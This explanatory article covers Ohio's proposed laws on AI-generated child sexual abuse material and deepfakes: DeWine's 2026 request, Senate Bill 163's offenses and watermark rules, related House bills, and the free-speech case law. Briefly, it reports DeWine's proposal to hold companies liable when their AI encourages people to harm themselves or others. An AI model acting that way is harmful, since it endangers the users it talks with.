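# Mike DeWine and Ohio's proposed laws on deepfakes and AI-generated child sexual abuse material

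## What has DeWine asked Ohio lawmakers to do about deepfakes and AI-generated abuse imagery?

On March 10, 2026, Ohio Governor Mike DeWine asked state lawmakers to outlaw child sexual abuse material made with artificial intelligence (AI). He made the request in his last State of the State address, the governor's annual speech to the legislature. DeWine, a Republican, has been governor since January 2019 and leaves office in January 2027. He was previously the state's attorney general and, from 1995 to 2007, a United States senator.

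A bill to do that was already before them. Attorney General Dave Yost proposed the first version in January 2024. Republican state senators Louis Blessing and Terry Johnson sponsored it then and again in 2025, as Senate Bill 163. The bill also covers watermarks on AI output and the misuse of people's voices and faces. The Senate passed it in May 2026. Six months later, Trau (2026) reported in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* that the state still had no substantial AI regulations.

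### Terms, and how a bill becomes law

AI-generated child sexual abuse material is sexual imagery of a child that someone has made or altered with AI, whether or not a real child appears in it. Ohio's bills and officials often use the term "child pornography" instead. A deepfake is an image, video or recording that someone has fabricated or altered by computer so that a person seems to have done or said something they did not.

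Deepfakes and AI-generated abuse imagery overlap only in part. An image that puts a real pupil's face on a naked body is both. A sexual image of a child who does not exist is abuse material, but not a deepfake of a real person. A cloned voice on the telephone is a deepfake and may have nothing to do with children or sex. Much of the legal argument in Ohio depends on whether the image shows a real child.

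In the bills, a "replica" of a persona is a fabricated or modified version of someone's voice, image or likeness that appears authentic. A watermark is a signal in AI-generated material that identifies it as such. Hunt (2025), in the *Columbus Dispatch* article *Ohio senators want to crack down on child pornography created with AI*, reported Blessing as saying that people would not see or hear the watermark in Senate Bill 163, but a machine could detect it in the file's metadata. Provenance data is information in or attached to a file that helps show where it came from and what later happened to it. Obscenity has a narrower meaning in law than in ordinary speech. It is sexual material that the First Amendment does not protect because it meets the Supreme Court's three-part *Miller* test.

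Ohio's legislature, the General Assembly, has a 33-member Senate and a 99-member House. A governor cannot introduce a bill, so a request in a speech has no effect until a member introduces one. The chamber's leaders send a new bill to a committee, which hears from the sponsors, then supporters and opponents. The committee may amend the bill, vote on it or take no action. The nonpartisan Legislative Service Commission publishes an analysis of what each bill would do. A bill that the committee approves needs a majority of the full chamber, then goes through the same steps in the other chamber. If the second chamber changes the text, the first must agree to the changes. The governor can then sign the bill, veto it or let it become law without a signature. Three-fifths of each chamber can override a veto.

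All of this has to happen within a two-year session. A bill that hasn't passed by the end dies, and its sponsors must start again under a new number, which is why the same proposal was Senate Bill 217 in 2024 and Senate Bill 163 in 2025. Election years leave even less time. In *Governor DeWine Delivers Final State Of The State*, a summary for the law firm Calfee, Halter & Griswold, Beachler (2026) expected a long break from the end of June until after the November election, then a quick "lame duck" session to finish DeWine's term. The 2026 election also changed the governor's party. In *Republicans in Ohio Senate send controversial abortion-related bills to DeWine*, Ingles (2026) described Republican lawmakers pushing the abortion-related bills through before a Democratic governor takes over.

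### The gap in existing law

Arguing for legislation, Blessing told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that current laws "require an actual real photo of a child to be able to prosecute someone", according to Ohio Capital Journal's *Backers urge Ohio lawmakers to pass AI restrictions*. He said prosecutors have trouble charging a person who generates an AI image because it is not a photograph.

Three neighboring statutes are at issue. Ohio ranks felonies in five degrees, the first being the most serious.

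- The Ohio Revised Code's *Section 2907.321* covers obscene material that has a minor "as one of its participants or portrayed observers". Creating or distributing it is a second-degree felony, and possessing obscene material with a minor as a participant is a fourth-degree felony.
- The Ohio Revised Code's *Section 2907.322* covers material that "shows a minor" engaging in sexual activity. The penalties are the same, but the prosecutor does not have to prove that the material is obscene.
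- The Ohio Revised Code's *Section 2907.323* covers nudity. It is a second-degree felony to photograph someone else's child naked, or to create or transfer material that shows the child naked, and a fifth-degree felony to possess or view such material. There are exceptions for artistic, medical, scientific and similar purposes, and for some cases in which the parents have consented in writing.

The three sections don't mention AI, but they also don't expressly limit the offense to photographs of real children, and section 2907.322 lists "create" separately from "photograph" and "film". The difficulty is the word "minor". If it means an actual person under 18, a prosecutor has to show that the material depicts one, and a wholly synthetic image does not. Sections 2907.321 and 2907.322 do let a judge or jury infer that a person in the material is a minor if its title, text or imagery depicts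 the person that way. This plainly helps when a real person's age is in doubt, but it is much less clear that it helps when there is no real person.

Hunt reported that Blessing has also described the gap more narrowly, as a loophole for AI images that are not explicitly based on a real person. By that account, an image made from a photograph of an actual child may already be illegal, and the loophole covers only purely synthetic images. In 2026, Mahoning Matters carried the unqualified statement that AI-made child pornography "falls outside the bounds of Ohio law".

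Yost's phrase, "gray area", fits the wording of the statutes better than either of the stronger claims. In their reported remarks, neither he nor Blessing cited an Ohio prosecution that had failed because there was no real photograph. But the state's prosecutors want the change, and Lou Tobin of the Ohio Prosecuting Attorneys Association testified for Senate Bill 163. He acknowledged that a Supreme Court ruling from the early 2000s on images with no real victim could pose a legal problem for any such law.

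### How the bills began

The effort began in the attorney general's office. In September 2023, Yost joined every other state attorney general in urging Congress to act on what they called a "new frontier for abuse". The Ohio Attorney General's *AG Yost Teams With Lawmakers to Protect Children From AI-Enabled Abuse* (2024), a news release of January 25, announced Senate Bill 217, which Yost had proposed and Blessing and Johnson were sponsoring. The release does not mention DeWine. Blessing later told Hunt that Yost had approached the General Assembly to fill a gap in the law.

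Yost argued in January 2024 that Ohio had long outlawed child pornography, but that the unchecked rise of AI "has created a gray area for predators". He wanted the existing laws to cover the new technology. His office described two ways of making the material. A user can type a short description and get an image of abuse, or put one person's face on another's body, combining photographs of children who have been abused with photographs of children who have not. The second method puts an identifiable child into abuse imagery, perhaps from an ordinary family snapshot, so the argument for criminalizing it does not depend on any view about fictional pictures.

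The sponsors' reasons were broader from the start. Blessing spoke in 2024 of protecting the safety and privacy of all Ohioans, "especially our children". When he and Johnson brought the bill back the next year, he told Hunt that peddling AI-generated child pornography is "effectively the same thing" as peddling the older kind. He also said he would rather have a regulated environment than leave the field to markets and the courts, which is an argument for much more than a criminal ban. Johnson has focused more on the abuse itself. In the Ohio Senate's *Senate Passes Blessing, Johnson Bill Criminalizing AI Child Pornography*, from May 2026, he said it was hard to imagine anyone creating depictions of children being harmed, but that Ohio sadly needed protections against it.

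Yost's best-known example, which he gave at the May 2025 hearing on Senate Bill 163, concerns financial fraud. When he was state auditor, a scammer imitated a school district's email system, posed as the district's financial controller and asked the accounts payable department to transfer funds. Yost said the department should have telephoned the controller to check. But a scammer who had cloned the controller's voice could make that call himself and "confirm" the transfer before anyone thought to ask. The email fraud was real but the call was hypothetical, so the example shows how a familiar safeguard could fail and is not evidence that voice cloning had yet been used this way on an Ohio school district. Yost used it to support the bill's identity fraud provisions, which don't necessarily involve child abuse.

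Senator Kent Smith, a Democrat from Euclid, asked Yost at the same hearing how much a state law could do about a "borderless" crime. Yost conceded that he would prefer federal laws and even international treaties, but he said Ohio could still forbid possession and use within the state, and that many state laws together might push Congress to act. Tobin told the senators that 38 states, including every state that borders Ohio, had enacted laws against artificially generated child sexual abuse material by April 2025.

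### DeWine before March 2026

There is little sign of DeWine's involvement in the first two years of Ohio's effort to pass these laws. His State of the State address on April 10, 2024, less than three months after Yost announced Senate Bill 217, would have been a natural occasion to back the bill. Axios' *DeWine focuses on Ohio kids in State of the State* lists his requests. He asked for schools to keep smartphones out of pupils' hands, and for a new law on children's social media accounts that could survive a constitutional challenge, since enforcement of the existing one was on hold while online platforms fought it. He also raised teacher training, career planning, hemp products, flavored tobacco, home visits by nurses and clinics in schools. The list does not mention AI, deepfakes or the use of a person's likeness. It may have omitted a passing remark about AI, but it probably would have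 included a call for a new felony, so there is no basis for saying that DeWine made one in 2024.

In the following year's address, DeWine (2025) did not mention AI, deepfakes or abuse imagery. His one large request about technology was a ban on cellphones during school hours in every district, which he got in that year's state budget.

The subject also didn't come up when DeWine discussed his plans for his final year in a long television interview, Ideastream's *The State of Ohio Show December 12, 2025* (2025). The host, Karen Kasler, asked about AI in connection with data centers and a possible investment bubble, and DeWine talked about jobs, electricity and water. His goals for the year included eyeglasses for schoolchildren, police work against violent repeat offenders and a stricter seatbelt law. His earliest documented request for a law on AI-generated abuse imagery therefore came three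 months later, more than two years after Yost's.

### The address of March 10, 2026

In the prepared text of his *State of the State Address*, DeWine (2026) asked the General Assembly for three pieces of legislation, in a passage on phones, screens and social media. The first would make it illegal in Ohio to "possess, create, or distribute child pornography that is created by Artificial Intelligence". He wanted something "much like the bill sponsored by Senator Blessing and Senator Johnson". He did not give the bill's number, but Beachler and the Ohio House's *Ohio lawmakers grappling with how to regulate AI* both identified it as Senate Bill 163.

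DeWine's second request was for a law against technology companies that allow their AI to "encourage, assist, endorse, or instruct" anyone to kill or harm themselves or others. He wanted the attorney general and county prosecutors to be able to pursue the companies both criminally and civilly. This request is separate from the one on abuse imagery, has its own pending bill, House Bill 524, and is in some ways more ambitious. It would protect adults as well as children, and it targets the companies that make the AI, while the first request targets anyone who creates, shares or keeps the images. DeWine did not say what a company would have to know, or fail to do, to have "allowed" such output.

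The third would require cellphone and technology companies to switch on parental controls automatically, so that parents could see and limit what their children use, when and for how long. According to Beachler's summary, parents would opt out of the controls instead of opting in.

DeWine's reasons were mostly about childhood in general. He called social media and excessive screen time thieves of children's time, and said that parents are best placed to deal with most of these problems. But he told the lawmakers that some things "can't be done without our actions", and described controlling the technology as a moral obligation. He cited the school phone ban as proof that a law could change things, saying that children were talking to each other at lunch again.

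The only item in the passage directly about AI imagery is DeWine's statement that 60 percent of children aged eight to 17 are concerned that someone will use AI to make inappropriate pictures of them. He gave no source for the figure, which measures worry rather than how often such pictures are made. It also concerns deepfakes of real children, while the ban he asked for would cover synthetic children too. He did not explain the gap in the statutes or describe an Ohio case. Yost and Blessing had already made that argument, and DeWine in effect relied on it by pointing to their bill.

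The AI requests drew the biggest applause of the speech, according to WYSU's *DeWine calls for Ohio laws on AI, seat belts* (2026), though the Journal-News reported that Republican legislative leaders were noncommittal afterwards.

### What he has endorsed

DeWine cited the Blessing and Johnson bill only as a model for a ban on creating, possessing and distributing AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The prepared text does not contain the word "deepfake" and has nothing about watermarks, provenance data, or replicas of a person's voice or likeness, whether for fraud or to damage a reputation. Hunt reported that the bill would also forbid sexual images of adults generated without their consent, but DeWine's request covered only children. He also did not mention a private right of action, which lets a harmed person sue instead of leaving enforcement to the state.

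No other statement by DeWine on these parts has come to light. Kasler said when introducing her December 2025 interview that DeWine almost never says what he will do with a bill before he does it, so his silence is a poor guide to whether he would sign a bill that contained these parts.

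## What would the bills forbid and require?

The three parts of Senate Bill 163, on abuse imagery, watermarks and likeness, all come from Senate Bill 217 of 2024. The version the Senate passed in May 2026 covers fewer images and fewer kinds of AI than the 2024 bill, and it punishes making abuse imagery more heavily.

### Abuse imagery

The Ohio General Assembly's *S. B. No. 217* relied on a new term, "simulated obscene material". This meant any visual depiction of a minor, including an AI image, that would violate one of Ohio's three existing statutes "if the minor depicted was a natural person", that is, a real child. Despite the name, the material did not always have to be obscene, because the statutes on sexual activity and nudity don't require obscenity. A drawing could also qualify, because the material did not have to look real.

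Making or transmitting such material would have been a third-degree felony, and buying or possessing it a fourth-degree felony. Websites, social media platforms, and internet and cellphone providers would have had to remove it within 24 hours of a notice from the attorney general or face civil penalties of up to $1,000 a day. In the Legislative Service Commission's *S.B. 217 Bill Analysis*, Strohacker (2024) pointed out that the Supreme Court had struck down a similar ban in 2002.

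Senate Bill 163 has no takedown rule, and its definitions have changed since its introduction. According to Strohacker's *S.B. 163 Bill Analysis* (2025), the April 2025 version forbade making or transmitting an "artificially generated depiction" of a minor, which had to show an actual, identifiable person. That would have left out purely synthetic children, the very images that Blessing had described as a loophole, although the possession offense still referred to "simulated obscene material". The text that the Senate passed, the Ohio General Assembly's *Sub. S. B. No. 163*, covers synthetic children again, but on stricter conditions. It uses two categories:

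- A "depiction of a purported minor" is a visual representation that a reasonable person would take for an actual minor, but that "may or may not depict an actual minor". The bill adds this category to section 2907.321, so the material is illegal only if it is obscene.
- An "artificially generated depiction" of a minor shows an actual person. Someone must have created or edited it with AI or another computer-based method, and a reasonable person must believe that it shows an actual person who is identifiable by face, likeness or some other distinguishing characteristic. The bill adds this category to sections 2907.322 and 2907.323, which cover sexual activity and nudity, so the prosecutor does not have to prove obscenity.

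The split follows the Supreme Court's distinction between images that involve a real child and images that don't. The "purported minor" definition does not mention AI and would cover a realistic image however someone made it. Read literally, it would even cover an obscene photograph of an adult who looks under 18. Mistake of age is not a defense.

*S.B. 163 Bill Analysis* (Fleeson and Keller, 2026) describes the new prohibitions as mirroring the existing ones, and the penalties would be the same. Creating or distributing the material would be a second-degree felony. Possessing it would be a fourth-degree felony, or a fifth-degree felony if it shows only nudity. An earlier conviction under any of the three statutes would raise the possession offenses by one degree.

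The change from a third-degree to a second-degree felony for making an image raises the longest possible sentence for one image from three years to 12. Kennedy's *S.B. 163 Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement* (2026) lists a prison term of nine months to three years for a third-degree felony. For a second-degree felony, the judge sets a minimum of two to eight years and a maximum 50 percent higher. Possession carries six to 18 months as a fourth-degree felony and six to 12 months as a fifth-degree felony.

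The bill has no lower penalty for minors. A student who makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate would commit the same offense as an adult, although the case would normally go to juvenile court. Kennedy expects few new cases in any one county and notes that most young people in the juvenile system for felonies go to local programs instead of state facilities.

The exceptions also come from existing law. Sections 2907.321 and 2907.322 exempt material with a genuine medical, scientific, educational, religious, governmental, judicial "or other proper purpose" if the person handling it is a doctor, researcher, teacher, librarian, prosecutor or someone else with a proper interest. The nudity statute adds artistic purposes, but it requires both a proper purpose and the written consent of a parent, guardian or custodian to create or transfer a nude image of someone else's child, and either one to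 possess it.

### Four images under the two bills

The table applies the two Senate bills to four kinds of image, assuming that none of the exceptions applies.

| Image | Senate Bill 217 (2024) | Senate Bill 163 (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic image of an invented child | Illegal if the same image of a real child would be | Illegal only if obscene |
| Computer-altered image of a real, identifiable child | Illegal if it shows sexual activity or nudity, or is obscene | The same, with higher penalties for making it |
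| Drawing of an invented child that nobody would take for real | Illegal on the same terms as a realistic image | Outside both new categories, even if obscene |
| Realistic sexual deepfake of an adult | Identity fraud, unless the adult consented | Identity fraud, unless the adult consented |

DeWine's request did not distinguish between real and invented children, so Senate Bill 163 does not go as far as he asked. The gap is probably smaller in practice, because a jury would likely find most explicit material of this kind obscene. The bill would mainly leave out images that show nudity without sexual conduct and images with serious artistic or other value.

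The table simplifies how the bills treat drawings. A computer-made drawing of a real child might still count as an "artificially generated depiction" even if it doesn't look like a photograph, because the test is whether a reasonable person would believe that it represents an identifiable person. A pencil drawing of the same child would not count because it wasn't made with a computer.

An image can also draw on photographs of real children without resembling any one of them. Such an image shows no identifiable child, so the prosecutor has to prove obscenity. Both new definitions cover only visual material, not written stories or cloned voices.

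### Watermarks and provenance data

Senate Bill 217 required a watermark on "any AI-generated product". Its definition of AI included systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, so the bill, read literally, would have required a watermark on a film recommendation. The 2026 text covers only generative AI, meaning systems that produce synthetic content such as text, images, video and audio.

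The bill requires two kinds of label. The first is a watermark, which is now a visible signal and is required only on images and videos. The second is provenance data, which people would usually need software to read and which is required in all AI-generated content, including text and sound. Provenance data is closer to the hidden watermark that Blessing described in 2025.

A "covered provider" must include provenance data. The term means anyone who creates a generative AI system that Ohio consumers can use for personal purposes. Business-to-business uses are exempt. There is no minimum number of users, so a student who puts a small image generator online would have the same duty as a large company. The watermark clause requires that AI systems "shall be programmed" to add the mark, but it does not name who is responsible. In practice, only the developer can ensure this.

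The bill would forbid removing a watermark only if the person does so knowingly, with intent to deceive a third party and to conceal that AI made the image, so cropping a picture to fit a page would not break the rule. The bill would also forbid knowingly distributing "fully generated" AI content with false information about its authenticity and intent to deceive. That wording leaves out a real photograph with a swapped face. The bill would not forbid stripping out provenance data or falsely labeling a genuine recording as AI-generated to discredit it.

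The attorney general can investigate, issue subpoenas and ask a court to order a violator to stop. The civil penalty of up to $10,000 applies only to people who remove watermarks, so a company that never adds them faces court orders and possible damages but no civil penalty.

Senate Bill 217 would have let a harmed person sue at once, and the court would have presumed that whoever removed a watermark had caused the harm unless that person proved otherwise. The 2026 text drops the presumption and requires a harmed person to file a complaint with the attorney general first. The person may sue for damages only if the attorney general has not sued within six months. If he does sue, the victim can no longer get damages this way, because the attorney general can seek only court orders and civil penalties, and the penalties go to a state consumer protection fund. He can instead settle with a provider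 during an investigation, on condition that it reimburses the people it harmed.

### How well the labels survive

*Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* (2026) introduces a report in which Microsoft researchers evaluated methods of this kind. They studied provenance data under C2PA, an industry standard that uses cryptographic signatures, as well as imperceptible watermarks and fingerprinting, which compares a file with a record of known ones. They modeled 60 combinations of the methods under realistic attacks. Only 20 gave what they call "high-confidence authentication", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably*. Those 20 relied on signed provenance data that still matched the content, or on a hidden watermark that led to a stored copy of such data. In Microsoft's *A new study explores how AI shapes what you can trust online*,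 one of the researchers said that linking provenance data with a watermark can give relatively high confidence.

Senate Bill 163 does not require that combination. Its definition of provenance data includes no signature, so a provider could apparently comply with a plain label that anyone could forge and that ordinary copying or sharing could remove. The visible watermark was not one of the methods in the Microsoft study. Viewers need no special software to see it, and it stays in the picture when someone copies it. But it can be edited like any other part of the picture, and the lack of a mark does not prove that an image is genuine.

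The watermark rules would be even harder to enforce for openly downloadable models, because people run them on their own computers and can change the software. A developer can build in a labeling step but can't ensure that every copy keeps it. The bill would probably still treat the developer as a covered provider, without giving the attorney general a practical way to control the copies. People who want to make abuse imagery have good reason to prefer such models, so the rules would probably do more against casual deception on commercial services than against the crime DeWine described.

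### Replicas of a person

Both Senate bills would add replicas to Ohio's crime of identity fraud, which already covers the misuse of names, account numbers and similar information. Under the 2026 text, it would be a crime to:

- let someone else use a replica of your own persona, with intent to defraud;
- create or use a replica to induce someone to make a financial decision or extend credit, without the express consent of the person it imitates;
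- create or use a replica with intent to damage the reputation of any person or entity;
- create, use or share a replica that shows a person naked, in sexual activity or in obscene material, without that person's consent;
- create, use or share a replica in order to commit or attempt child enticement.

In Yost's hypothetical, a caller who used a replica of the financial controller's voice would commit the offense covering credit and financial decisions. Senate Bill 217 would have applied that offense to any replica used "in a manner that would induce" such a decision, while the 2026 text applies only if the user acts knowingly or intentionally.

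In WYSO's *Ohio bill calls for AI watermarks, criminalizes 'simulated obscene material' of kids*, Blessing said that Senate Bill 217 would not target two consenting adults who make AI pornography. Nor would its successor, whose offense on sexual replicas requires a lack of consent. That offense now excludes minors, whom the abuse-imagery statutes cover, and "impaired persons", such as adults whose mental or physical condition leaves them substantially unable to resist or consent. But the new category of artificially generated depictions includes only minors. A sexual deepfake of an impaired adult therefore seems to fall outside both sets of new offenses, which looks like a drafting mistake. It could be covered if its maker also meant to damage someone's reputation, or if a court decides that altered material still "shows" an impaired person under the existing statutes.

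Identity fraud is a fifth-degree felony by default. The charge rises with the amount of money involved, reaching a second-degree felony at $150,000, and goes up one more degree if the victim is a minor, an elderly person, a disabled adult, or an active-duty service member or their spouse. This scale suits fraud but fits sexual deepfakes poorly, because they often involve no money and so would usually remain at the lowest level. The victim of a sexual deepfake could also sue under Ohio's existing law on the dissemination of intimate images.

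The 2026 text exempts anyone who provides or develops technology used to make a replica, unless they commit the violation themselves. A user who makes a sexual deepfake of an adult with a commercial app commits identity fraud, but the app's developer does not. Senate Bill 217 had no such exemption. The 2026 exemption does not cover the three statutes on abuse imagery, but a prosecutor who charged a developer under section 2907.321 or 2907.322 would have to prove that the developer knew the character of the material.

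### The House bills on deepfakes

House Bill 367 of 2023–24 and its successor, House Bill 185, rely mainly on property rights and civil lawsuits. Republican Representative Adam Mathews sponsored both. Ohio law already gives people a property right in their persona, but only if the persona has commercial value and someone uses it for a commercial purpose. Strohacker's *H.B. 367 Bill Analysis* (2024) and Briggs's *H.B. 185 Bill Analysis* (2025) describe nearly identical changes. Each bill would remove both conditions, so that people who are not famous could sue too.

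The bills would also ban "malicious deepfake recordings", meaning realistic false recordings whose makers intend the falsehood to harm someone. Such a recording would be lawful with the written consent of the person it shows, or with a conspicuous disclaimer that also identifies the maker or distributor. Parody that a reasonable person would not believe would not need a disclaimer, but a political advertisement always would. Neither a disclaimer nor parody would excuse a recording that is pornographic or depicts someone under 17. The abuse-imagery statutes, by contrast, protect everyone under 18.

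In *Ohio lawmakers want to crack down on AI deepfakes*, the reporter Morgan Trau illustrated the rule with pictures of Mathews, made with his permission. An AI image of him with "Joe Biden" written on his shirt would need a disclaimer, but a crude drawing of him would not. Under the bill as introduced, whether the AI image needed a disclaimer would also depend on whether Trau meant to harm him.

A victim could claim actual damages or a set amount between $2,500 and $10,000, with up to $15,000 more if the case involved extortion. Using a malicious deepfake for extortion would be a third-degree felony. The bill as introduced also forbade distributing malicious deepfakes "recklessly", but a committee amended it in May 2026. WYSU's *Ohio bill to crack down on deepfakes gets some edits* (2026) quoted Mathews as saying the target was people who "know something is false" and share it anyway.

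In February 2024, Representative Joe Miller, a Democrat from Amherst, announced a bill on deepfakes in elections. The Ohio House of Representatives' *Rep. Joe Miller Introduces Legislation to Combat AI Deepfake Election Fraud* (2024) cited robocalls in New Hampshire that had imitated President Biden. Wendel's *H.B. 410 Bill Analysis* (2024) explains that anyone who made and spread a deepfake to influence an election would have had to disclose the manipulation. In the last 90 days before the vote, such deepfakes would have been illegal even with a disclosure. People harmed by a violation could have sued, but the bill included no criminal penalty.

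Miller's next bill, the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 362* of 2025–26, requires disclosure during those 90 days instead of banning the material. It exempts satire and parody, and the usual fine is at most $1,000. Senate Bill 163 could punish the same campaign video much more harshly, because its reputation offense is a felony, applies all year and has no express exception for satire.

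## Would the bills survive a free-speech challenge?

Most of Senate Bill 163's ban on abuse imagery would probably survive a First Amendment challenge. Two provisions are much more vulnerable: the ban on keeping obscene images of invented children in one's own home, and the offense of using a replica to damage someone's reputation. Ohio law generally treats the provisions of a statute as separable, so a court could strike down either one and leave the rest in force.

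The Legislative Service Commission's constitutional warning concerns only the abuse-imagery offenses. Fleeson and Keller wrote that a court might find them contrary to the First Amendment, because the Supreme Court struck down a similar federal law in 2002 in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, a case the Commission had already cited in its analysis of the bill as introduced. They describe the 1996 law in that case as a ban on "simulated obscene material", but one of that law's main defects was that it did not require the material to be obscene. Senate Bill 163 does require obscenity for material depicting invented children, so the two laws are less alike than they suggest.

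### The 2002 ruling

In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court let states ban sexual images of children even if the images are not obscene. Justice Anthony Kennedy, in the *Ashcroft* majority opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, gave two reasons for that ruling, both of which depend on a real child having been abused. The image is a permanent record of the abuse, so each new copy injures the child again. Sales also give producers a financial motive to abuse more children.

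The federal Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996 went further and banned any sexually explicit image that "is, or appears to be, of a minor". Kennedy wrote that a virtual image "records no crime and creates no victims by its production", so *Ferber* did not apply. The government also could not defend the act as a ban on obscenity, because it covered works with serious artistic value. Kennedy mentioned *Romeo and Juliet* and the films *Traffic* and *American Beauty* as works on the same themes. The act was overbroad, meaning it banned a substantial amount of protected speech along with what Congress could ban.

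The government also argued that abusers might show virtual images to children to seduce them, and that the images might encourage viewers to commit abuse. Kennedy answered that the state can punish those acts directly, and that a mere tendency to encourage crime does not justify a ban on speech. Another argument was that virtual images sustained the market for real ones, which Kennedy found implausible because few producers would risk prosecution for abusing a child if a computer image would sell as well. Finally, the government feared that defendants would escape conviction by claiming that real images were virtual. Kennedy replied that the government could not suppress lawful speech to reach unlawful speech.

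Justice Clarence Thomas took this last argument more seriously. He voted to strike down the act because the government could not name one defendant who had won an acquittal that way. But he wrote that a narrower law might be valid if technology ever made it impossible to prove that a child was real.

The act also covered innocent photographs of real children that someone had altered to look sexual. Kennedy observed that these "implicate the interests of real children", but the Court did not rule on that part of the act because nobody had challenged it.

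Senate Bill 217 of 2024 would have conflicted with *Ashcroft* because it covered images of invented children in sexual activity or nudity even if they were not obscene. DeWine's request for a ban on AI-made "child pornography" has the same problem if taken literally, although the bill he cited as a model now avoids it.

### Obscene images of invented children

Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene if it meets three conditions. The average person, applying community standards, must find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest in sex. The work must show sexual conduct, as state law defines it, in a patently offensive way. And as a whole it must lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. In *Ashcroft*, Kennedy assumed that apparent age matters to this test, so a picture of a young child might be obscene where a similar picture of an adult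 would not.

Congress used obscenity law to rebuild its ban in the PROTECT Act of 2003, which includes a provision covering obscene depictions of minors whether or not the child exists. The Senate passed the final bill 98 to 0 while DeWine was a senator, so he did not vote against it. Ohio's Senate Bill 163 takes the same approach but also requires that a reasonable person would believe the image shows an actual minor.

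The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the Midwest, has upheld the federal provision. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (CounselStack), a man convicted of receiving obscene anime images argued that they showed no real children. The court ruled that the First Amendment does not protect obscene images, whether or not they show real children. Ohio's proposed offenses of making and distributing obscene images would therefore have a good chance of surviving a free-speech challenge.

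The Supreme Court held in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), however, that a state cannot punish someone merely for possessing obscenity at home. *United States v. Anderegg* applied that rule to AI-generated images. According to Judge Lee's 2026 opinion in the case, prosecutors accuse a software engineer of using the image generator Stable Diffusion on his laptop to make realistic sexual images of young children, and of sending such material to a minor. They concede that the images depict no actual child.

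In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed the possession charge and kept the charges of producing, distributing and transferring the images. The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, upheld the dismissal on August 25, 2026. According to the opinion in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), prosecutors repeated the arguments that had failed in *Ashcroft*. Kennedy had left room for evidence of "a significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual images and abuse, but the prosecutors offered none.

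Lee found the research inconclusive on whether viewing child pornography leads people to commit sex offenses. In 2021, the United States Sentencing Commission found that 43.9 percent of people sentenced for possessing child pornography had also engaged in aggravating conduct before or during the offense. But the commission had reported in 2012 that most research does not show that viewing such material by itself causes people to commit sex offenses.

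*Stanley* binds Ohio's courts, though *Anderegg* does not, and Senate Bill 163 has no exception for possession at home. Someone who had only kept obscene images of invented children on a home computer would have a strong defense. If he had also generated them, prosecutors could charge him with creating them, the more serious felony under the bill. The Seventh Circuit did not decide whether *Stanley* protects making an obscene image for private use, because the appeal concerned only possession.

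The Supreme Court could change this. In a separate opinion that Law.co also reproduces, Lee and one colleague asked the Court for guidance, noting that AI images are now almost indistinguishable from photographs. Two writers at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, also want the Court to act. Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, argued that the 2002 Court could not have imagined such material at this scale and that its reasoning should be reconsidered. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, called on the justices to clarify the law on obscenity and virtual images.

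### Altered images of real children

The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, has largely answered the question that *Ashcroft* left open. Dean Boland, a lawyer and technology expert, altered stock photographs of two girls, aged five and six, so that they appeared to be engaged in sex acts. He used the pictures when testifying as an expert witness for defendants in child pornography cases, to show that a viewer could not tell real images from fakes. The girls' families sued him under federal law and won $300,000. In *Jane Doe, et al v. Dean Boland* (2012), Judge Jeffrey Sutton upheld the award and held that the First Amendment did not protect the images.

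Sutton's main reason was that the girls were real and identifiable, so the pictures injured their reputations and privacy even though no one was abused in the making of them. He also found little expressive value in the images, because an artist can get the same effect with an adult or an invented child. Boland argued that a picture harms a child only if she learns of it while she is still a minor. Sutton disagreed, holding that creating the images and first showing them to others was enough to harm the girls.

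The Second and Eighth Circuits had already upheld criminal convictions on similar grounds. New Hampshire's Supreme Court reached the opposite result in 2008, but the law it reviewed addressed only the harm from recording live sexual performances by children. Ohio's bill expressly covers altered images, so the state could defend it by citing the injury to the child's privacy and reputation. This provision is probably the safest part of the bill, and it covers the deepfakes that DeWine said children fear.

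Senate Bill 163 may need one limit to survive a free-speech challenge. It requires an identifiable "actual person," but its definition does not say that this person must be under 18. According to the ABA Journal's *Lawyer Acting as Expert Witness Violated Child Porn Law With Court Exhibits*, the Sixth Circuit had said earlier in the Boland litigation that Boland could lawfully have turned a picture of an adult into one of a minor, unless the result was obscene. If a prosecutor used the bill against someone who had made a famous adult look 12, a court would probably confine the offense to images of people who really are minors.

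### Nudity

An earlier Ohio case, *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), limits the nudity offense. Columbus police found four photographs of naked adolescent boys in Clyde Osborne's home, and the state convicted him of possession under section 2907.323, which Senate Bill 163 would extend to artificial images. The U.S. Supreme Court held that *Stanley* did not protect him, because Ohio was trying to protect the children in the pictures and destroy the market for such pictures, not to control his thoughts.

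The First Amendment protects pictures that show nudity and nothing more. Ohio's statute survived because the Ohio Supreme Court had read it to cover only a "lewd exhibition or graphic focus on the minor's genitals". Osborne still got a new trial because nobody had told the jury about that requirement.

Ohio courts would probably read the new possession offense the same way. The offense might then not cover a fake picture of a classmate simply standing naked, although the bill's wording does. *Osborne* also relied partly on the fact that a photograph records a child's abuse, which a fake may not do. The state would also need Sutton's reasoning about reputation and privacy to defend the offense.

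### The watermark as compelled speech

The First Amendment also limits a state's power to make people speak. The most lenient standard for such requirements comes from another Ohio case, *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). A Columbus lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without saying that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose this. A state may make advertisers disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome.

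Ohio would argue that "AI made this image" is that kind of fact. The argument is strongest for a company that sells an image generator and has to tell customers what its product makes. It is weaker for the finished pictures, which may be political cartoons or art rather than advertisements. Their makers would have to display the state's message wherever they showed them. The bill has no exception for images that nobody could mistake for real, even though labeling them would not prevent any deception.

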